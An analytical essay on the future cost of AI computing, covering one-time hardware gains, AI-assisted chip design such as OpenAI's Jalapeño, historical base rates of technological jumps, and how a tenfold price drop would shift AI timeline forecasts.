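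The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that each new technology speeds up growth. Growth slowed after transistors arrived and again after the first microprocessor, and jumped only about fourteen years later, in the mid-1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. After 1945, a forecast that each period's growth rate would continue into the next would have been too optimistic four times out of five. But each of the four declines is small enough to be noise, while the rises of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. On a cautious reading, the growth rate rose twice in a century and a half, and only one of those rises coincided with a new kind of switch.

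Electronics also replaced a technology that had barely been improving. By Nordhaus's estimates, the best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and their price had barely fallen for decades. Almost any device with room to improve would have raised the growth rate. Vacuum tubes and then transistors could get faster year after year, and they replaced the working parts of the whole machine, so they met every requirement for a lasting change. To raise the growth rate today, a successor to silicon would have to improve faster than AI chips do now, which is 25–50% a year on most estimates. If progress in silicon dropped to 10% a year, the successor would only have to improve faster than that. A severe slowdown would therefore make a lasting increase easier to achieve, but only because the growth rate would already have fallen.

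### Can one-time gains add up to a trend?

A steady supply of one-time gains produces the same curve as continuous improvement. To sustain 37% annual growth, the industry needs a twofold gain every 2.2 years, a tenfold gain every 7.3 years or a 1.2-fold gain every seven months. No single gain has to be repeatable, as long as another is ready in time.

Nvidia's record shows that a series of one-time gains can sustain rapid growth for at least a decade. The peak speed of its chips rose a thousandfold between 2012 and 2022. Better manufacturing contributed only about 2.5-fold, or 10% a year, and one-time gains contributed the other 400-fold, or 82% a year. This is a better argument for optimism than the smoothness of Kurzweil's graph, because the source of each gain is known.

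The remaining gains look much smaller. A generous list might include a 1.7-fold gain if Nvidia's margin fell from 70% to 50%, 2.5-fold from stacking memory on logic, 2.6-fold from cutting 4-bit numbers to 2 bits, and 1.2-fold from free networking. Together these multiply to about 13-fold, or eight years of progress at 37% a year. The true figure would be lower because the stacked memory gain applies only to generating text, several of the gains would overlap, and nobody knows whether large models can work with 2-bit numbers throughout.

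Lists like this one have usually been too short. But the biggest unexpected gains came mainly from shorter numbers and lower instruction overhead, which have much less room left for improvement, so future surprises will have to come from elsewhere. Smaller transistors can't supply them indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models transistor scaling and estimates that miniaturisation will end by the time a transistor's key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, if not before.

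### AI that designs chips

Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which better computers help engineers build better computers, was weak while people did the research, but it could become strong if AI took over. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) worked out when that would speed up progress. They are researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI.

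Their answer depends on r, the number of times chip technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is 3, doubling the total research makes chips eight times better (2³). They use the total because each generation of chips builds on what engineers learned before.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that the number of them grows in proportion to computing power per dollar. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four years, the next ones go like this:

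| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 3 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the recent history of FLOP per dollar that r is about 5. They assume that labour makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which gives an r of about 3 for labour alone. They double the labour figure because better hardware also lets people train more capable AI researchers. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries are gone, and reduce it somewhat further because experts expect physical limits. They estimate "very roughly" a 65% chance that this loop would keep accelerating by itself if no human obstacles slowed it. They describe the work as a rough note in which they have limited confidence.

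The estimate of r is weakest in its reliance on past growth in FLOP per dollar, much of which came from gains that can't happen again. If FLOP per dollar has been growing by 32% a year and r is 5, total research must have been growing by about 5.7% a year. Had the same research produced only the 10% a year that manufacturing contributes, r would have been about 1.7, or about 1 for labour alone, which is at the threshold for acceleration. Doubling the labour-only figure to account for more capable AI would bring it back to about 2. The case for acceleration therefore still holds, but by a much smaller margin. Ho and colleagues give another reason to expect r to fall, which is that research on conventional chips may yield much less as the chips approach their physical limits.

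AI also matters less if it only makes human engineers more productive, because the resulting gains in computing don't feed back into research. Suppose AI tools permanently double what hardware researchers get done, with labour accounting for 3 of the 5 in r and everything else unchanged. Growth in FLOP per dollar would jump from 32% to 56% in the first year, fall to about 41% after ten years, and eventually return to 32% as the total of past research caught up with the faster rate of work. Chips would end up with eight times the FLOP per dollar they would otherwise have had, a lead of seven and a half years, and about half of that lead would arrive in the first decade. This would be one of the largest gains available, but it would still be a one-time gain.

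### What AI had done for chips by late 2026

The tools for designing chips have improved quickly, most of all in writing and checking the code that describes a chip's logic. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) collects figures from vendors and their customers, who measured against different baselines. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, says its AI agents cut one checking loop from five weeks to less than a day. Its rival Synopsys claims up to a 50-fold speedup for checking code, but only a twofold speedup, or fivefold in select cases, for the whole process from specification to checked code. Fujitsu reports 10–30% higher productivity in writing the code. Gains are harder to find in the physical layout of a chip, where a single run of the software can take days or weeks.

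Better chip designs matter more than shorter design times, and AI's contribution to better designs looks modest so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip has laid out parts of three generations of TPUs. *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, published by Tom's Hardware in May 2026, describes ArchAgent, a University of California, Berkeley system that invents rules for which data a processor should keep in its fast on-chip memory. In two days it found a rule that made a processor 5.3% faster on Google's programs. On older tests that engineers had studied for years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Its developers say that people still supplied the ideas and steered the system.

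The most complete example is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI and Broadcom announced in June 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI's Jalapeño chip claims major AI speed boost*, AI tools helped the engineers explore designs, check them faster and improve the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from first design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* estimates that this usually takes two to three years. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team, and still consider that extremely fast.

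If chips reach buyers 15 to 27 months sooner, that would give a one-time gain of 1.4 to 1.9 times, by the shift formula with growth of 32% a year. Designers would also bring out each later generation earlier, but they would not necessarily release generations more often. The next version of OpenAI's chip is reportedly due in 2028, the same year as Nvidia's Feynman.

In OpenAI's tests, its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems*). The tests did not include Nvidia's newer Rubin. Broadcom's chief executive says that early samples cut the cost of running models by about half. That would equal 2.2 years of improvement at 37% a year, though some of the saving presumably comes from not paying Nvidia's margin.

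The way the chip achieved this also fits the pattern of one-time gains. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives its peak speed as 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about a third of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Its advantage comes from moving data less, because the designers split the chip into 64 slices and gave each its own share of the HBM. This is a real gain, but the next chip starts with it already in place. Jalapeño also needs 216 GB of HBM, and TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reported that Broadcom's chief executive says this memory holds down the profit on such chips. AI design tools have so far done little to reduce the cost of memory.

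Manufacturing time limits how quickly the feedback loop can repeat. If Shan and colleagues are right that design began in mid-2024 and took 16 months, the design was ready in late 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chips in its data centres by the end of 2026, which leaves about a year for manufacturing, testing and installation. Even if AI could design a chip in an afternoon, the chip couldn't start helping with research until many months later. Faster growth would then require larger gains from each generation of chips. Those gains are most likely to come from research on new devices and manufacturing processes, which depends partly on physical experiments.

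If AI did overcome these delays, it would also use up the remaining room for improvement faster. The 19 years of energy-efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimate remain for conventional chips would last only about seven years if efficiency doubled every year. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become roughly three million times as efficient as today's before reaching Landauer's limit, if each 8-bit operation erased about ten bits. Like human engineers, AI could get there only by developing a successor to the conventional transistor.

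## How likely is a sudden jump, and how soon could it count?

The cost of computing seems unlikely to fall tenfold within any one- or two-year period in the next decade. The record of past technologies suggests a chance of perhaps 5%. Even if engineers demonstrated a device today that could make this possible, most buyers would probably wait five years or more to benefit, because factories need time to make it in quantity and sellers keep prices high while chips are scarce.

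### How often technologies jump

The largest collection of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020. They gathered suspected cases of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, and found data on 38 related trends. They then extended each trend at its past rate to see how early each new data point had arrived. A point more than ten years ahead of schedule counted as a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years ahead as a large discontinuity. They called a jump "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke it.

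Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large and robust jump. Ten events caused these jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a New York bridge, a German long-range gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a material that became superconducting at an unusually high temperature.

AI Impacts treats its figures, including the 32%, as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend will jump, because the researchers picked trends in which someone suspected a jump. Some of the series are short, though, so there may have been jumps outside the period they cover.

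Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as size or speed, than in broader measures of performance or value. Counting jumps of any size, robust or not, product features averaged 4.6 per trend and everything else averaged 0.7. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several famous jumps that did little for the people paying for them.

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump | What it was worth in practice |
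|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | about 2,100 years | A ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 years | Never filled its holds and ran at a loss |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | about 230 years | Small shells, accurate enough only to hit a city |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years | No clear fall in the cost of explosive power |

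Optical processors could follow the same pattern. A single feature, such as operations per watt or the time to solve one small problem, could improve a hundredfold with little gain in cost-effectiveness.

However, prices do sometimes fall suddenly. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) includes aluminium, which fell from 8 dollars a pound in the late 1880s to 58 cents by 1895, after a new extraction process came into use. The price had fallen by only a dollar in the previous fifteen years. The price sources conflict badly and the case study is unfinished, but it suggests that a new process can cut a price by more than 90% within a decade.

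Some jumps could also have been predicted. Aeroplanes improved faster than ships for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two airmen did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace similarly argues that an observer could have predicted the jump in missiles by following the trend for rockets. Optical processors could cross such a threshold if they became precise and large enough to run ordinary models cheaply, and their rapid progress would then be visible beforehand. So far the most capable one is about as efficient as a GPU from 2020.

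### Has the cost of computing ever jumped?

None of the 38 trends is the cost of computing. The closest is telecommunications. Cables under the Atlantic were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in their total capacity from 1956 to 2018. Capacity had already been growing quickly, and fibre continued that growth.

The 1940s are the best candidate for a jump in computing itself. By Nordhaus's figures, the median cost of a calculation on machines of the 1940s was about 28% of the median for 1900 to 1939. Costs had been falling by only about 1.1% a year, so a drop that large would have taken about 115 years at the old rate. It took roughly 24, which put computing about 90 years ahead of schedule. But estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, which is almost as large as the gain, so AI Impacts would probably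 not call the jump robust. Its size also depends on how slow earlier progress had been, and as late as 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five.

Computing now improves so quickly that a jump worth a given number of years of progress must be far larger than it would be if progress were slower. At 37% a year, ten years of progress is a 23-fold gain, and a hundred years is a 47-trillion-fold gain. Forethought estimates that only about a three-million-fold gain remains before Landauer's limit, so a hundred-year jump, which AI Impacts calls "large", could not happen unless progress first slowed a great deal. Even a tenfold gain, worth about seven years at this pace, would fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts' study counts as a discontinuity.

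The base rate is therefore only a rough guide. Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year per trend, or about 0.14% including smaller robust ones. Grace also counts nine robust events since 1900, or about 0.2% a year per trend if all 38 series cover the whole period. These figures imply a 1–2% chance per decade of a jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

Some considerations raise that estimate. A tenfold gain is less than ten years of progress at the present pace, and smaller jumps are presumably more common. Companies are also spending billions on known candidate technologies. A slowdown in ordinary chips would make these investments safer, because a new device would keep its lead longer.

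Other considerations make a jump less likely. Trends that grew at a steady rate were about half as likely to jump as irregular ones, and the cost of a computer depends on many components that a new device would not change. The 5% estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it allows generously for the reasons to go higher.

A jump might come with faster growth. Grace reports that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Vacuum tubes fit the pattern, but optical fibre doesn't.

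### From a working device to a cheap chip

Neither the original transistor nor the MOSFET, the type used in nearly every chip today, caused a visible sudden drop in the price of computing. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, but the first transistor computers in Nordhaus's data date from 1956. Computation per dollar grew no faster in the decade after 1956 than in the decade before. The MOSFET followed in 1959 and was at first slower and less reliable than the kind it later replaced. Its main advantage was that engineers could keep shrinking it, but the benefits took many years to appear.

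One reason for such delays is yield, the share of finished products that work. A defective part is especially expensive in an AI chip because the maker may not discover the defect until after joining the part to costly memory. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, a B200 contains about 2,900 dollars' worth of high-bandwidth memory and costs 1,100 dollars to package. If a new optical part were free but ruined one package in ten, the 6,400 dollars lost on each ruined package would add about 700 dollars to the cost of each of the nine that worked.

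Software problems and the difficulty of buying from an unfamiliar supplier also slow adoption. Software problems helped keep the measured speed of AMD's MI300X below its theoretical speed, for example. Google's TPU v6e has offered the best price-performance in Epoch AI's data since late 2024, yet it never accounted for more than about 6% of quarterly spending on AI chips. In its best quarter, it provided about 19% of the computing power sold. Its share of spending was lower partly because Epoch AI values the chip at Google's low internal cost.

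Chip designers also choose their devices years ahead, and Nvidia has already announced its plans for 2028. A chip takes roughly one to three years to design and about another year to manufacture, test and install, so a device proven in 2027 would be unlikely to reach data centres before about 2030. The first version would probably serve a narrow purpose.

After that, its makers would need factories. When the factories already exist, adoption can be fast. Blackwell chips rose from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. But Blackwell was an unusually easy case, because Nvidia sold it to existing customers, who could run the software they already had, and TSMC made it with a variant of a familiar process.

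A newcomer would take much longer to gain a significant share of the market. Companies spent about 196 billion dollars on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A new device whose sales started at 1 billion dollars a year and doubled annually would reach a tenth of the market in a little over four years if total spending stayed the same, or in about ten years if spending grew by 50% a year. The average dollar would then buy 1.9 times as much computing power, assuming the device was ten times as cost-effective as everything else. A large chipmaker that adopted the device could increase sales faster, but it would still have to equip the production lines.

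Memory is a current example of how slowly supply responds. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). As makers switched production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts expected another 58–63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. So the sudden change buyers have seen in 2026 is a rise in cost, caused by a shortage of factories for a mature technology.

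### Why prices would fall later than costs

The B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, and Epoch AI puts the gross margin at about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. If a new process cut that cost by 90% and Nvidia kept the same profit per chip, the price would fall by only 18%.

While chips are scarce, their price might not fall at all, even if they become cheaper to make. If a million chips are for sale and two million people each want one, the seller can raise the price until half of them drop out. The price then depends on what the millionth buyer will pay, rather than on the cost of making each chip. Similarly, if a new chip is ten times as fast but costs no more to make, the seller can charge almost ten times as much for it as long as most buyers still have to use older chips. Computation per dollar then barely improves. Buyers gain when the seller can make enough chips to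 satisfy them or when a rival offers something similar.

Cost increases reach buyers much sooner. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's servers will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027 because memory has become so expensive. On a $32,000 chip, 15% is $4,800, which is more than the total cost of the HBM in a B200. The comparison is rough, since servers also contain ordinary DRAM and newer chips carry more HBM, but it suggests that Nvidia is protecting its 75% company-wide margin as well as recovering its costs. Fortune presents the increase as evidence of the memory makers' power, while Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia could afford to absorb it.

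If an optical processor made arithmetic almost free but still needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmakers would compete for the same scarce memory, and memory suppliers could raise their prices until they captured much of the saving.

Sellers of AI services have also kept part of the recent cost savings. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI companies' margins on running models rose from under 40% to over 70% within a few months, while the average price per token fell sharply. The cost of running the models therefore went from more than 60% of the price to less than 30%, which means it fell by more than twice the factor that prices did.

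Who owns the new device matters for forecasts of AI progress. A developer that makes its own chips, as Google does, would get the full saving on its own computation as soon as the chips worked, while one that buys from Nvidia might wait years for most of the saving.

### What forecasters expected, and what happened

Around 2021, optimists about hardware argued that transistor density had followed a steady trend for fifty years despite repeated predictions that the trend would end. The industry's roadmap at the time allowed for about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, about 20 times the density of existing GPUs. After that, manufacturers could stack layers of logic, replace DRAM with a denser kind of memory, and join many chips into larger machines. Optimists gave no dates for most of these steps.

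Critics replied that extra transistors would be of little use without enough power to run them. One critic expected the cost of computing to follow energy efficiency closely, and gave a 65% chance that chips would do ten times as much work per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance that they would do a hundred times as much.

Transistor density has fallen far behind the roadmap. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly twice the 2021 figure, and Blackwell barely improved on it. The critics' estimate of energy efficiency looks more accurate. Operations per watt at 16 bits rose 2.9-fold between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024, and the same pace would give about an eightfold gain by 2028. But the cost of computing did not follow energy efficiency closely, because electricity is a small part of it. The optimists were right that progress would continue, although larger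 packages and lower-precision number formats contributed more than density did. No new kind of memory has replaced DRAM.

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected slower progress than Cotra did. The table shows what each view implied for the eleven quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

| Forecast or record | Growth per year | Gain per dollar over the period |
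|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 18% | 1.6-fold |
| Cotra | 32% | 2.1-fold |
| Record, counting 16-bit speed for the GB300 | about 30% | about 2-fold |
| Record, in peak bit-operations | 40% | 2.5-fold |

Cotra's rate has been much closer. The tournament's 18% is an average for 2024 to 2050, so a slow decade later could still make it correct, but its starting point was already wrong. Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 and called it striking that some were already inaccurate, although they were made two years after Cotra's. One team complained about faulty price data, which came from an outdated Wikipedia article that left out Nvidia's AI chips.

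Some of the teams' reasons have held up better than others. One team suggested that people might lose interest in ever more efficient chips, but spending on AI chips rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Several warned that a war over Taiwan could raise prices, which hasn't happened. Another said that processors' raw speed might stop mattering and that better memory would decide performance, so forecasters might need to measure "effective FLOP rate". Only one team made that argument, but it describes the present problem best.

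One team's strongest reason to expect a sudden drop in price was the prospect of an optical breakthrough, which has not arrived after four years. That is weak evidence against such a breakthrough, because an event with a 5% chance per decade would usually not happen within four years. The 49% annual growth rate that Epoch AI (2026) still gave in November leaves out this year's rise in memory prices. If server prices rise by 15% in 2027 without faster chips, computation per dollar will fall by 13%.

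### How far would a tenfold jump move a forecast?

Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips add up to about 39 billion dollars in 2023, 120 billion in 2024 and 196 billion in 2025. Companies got 23% more computing power per dollar in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024. Combining the growth in spending with the growth in computing power per dollar, companies bought about 12 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023, an average increase of 3.4-fold a year.

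At that pace, a tenfold fall in the cost of computing equals 1.9 years of growth. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth. The last column also includes gains from better algorithms, assuming they keep tripling the value of a FLOP every year, as Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast found they had.

| Growth in spending | Growth in computation per dollar | Years gained by a tenfold jump | With algorithms tripling the value each year |
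|---|---|---|---|
| 124% (2023–2025) | 53% (2023–2025) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 32% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 32% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 10% | 18 | 1.9 |

These figures assume that the whole market gets the full gain at once. If the device took a fifth of spending in its first year, a forecast would move by 0.8 years at the 2023–2025 pace. If sellers kept enough of the gain that buyers got only a threefold improvement, the forecast would move by 0.9 years. But companies might spend more on computing if it became cheaper, which would make the shift larger.

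The last row describes a world in which developers have reached the limit of what they can spend and ordinary chips have nearly stopped improving. In that world, a jump would be worth ten times as many years of progress as it is now, unless algorithms kept improving quickly. They might not, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and would probably find fewer if it were scarce.

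A forecaster can multiply the size of the shift by its probability. At the 2023–2025 pace, a 5% chance of a jump worth 1.9 years moves the average forecast by about five weeks. In the slowest case, the same chance moves it by almost a year, and a slowdown that severe would give companies more reason to develop a successor to silicon. The possibility of a jump therefore matters little to forecasts of the next few years, and much more to forecasts that put transformative AI decades away.
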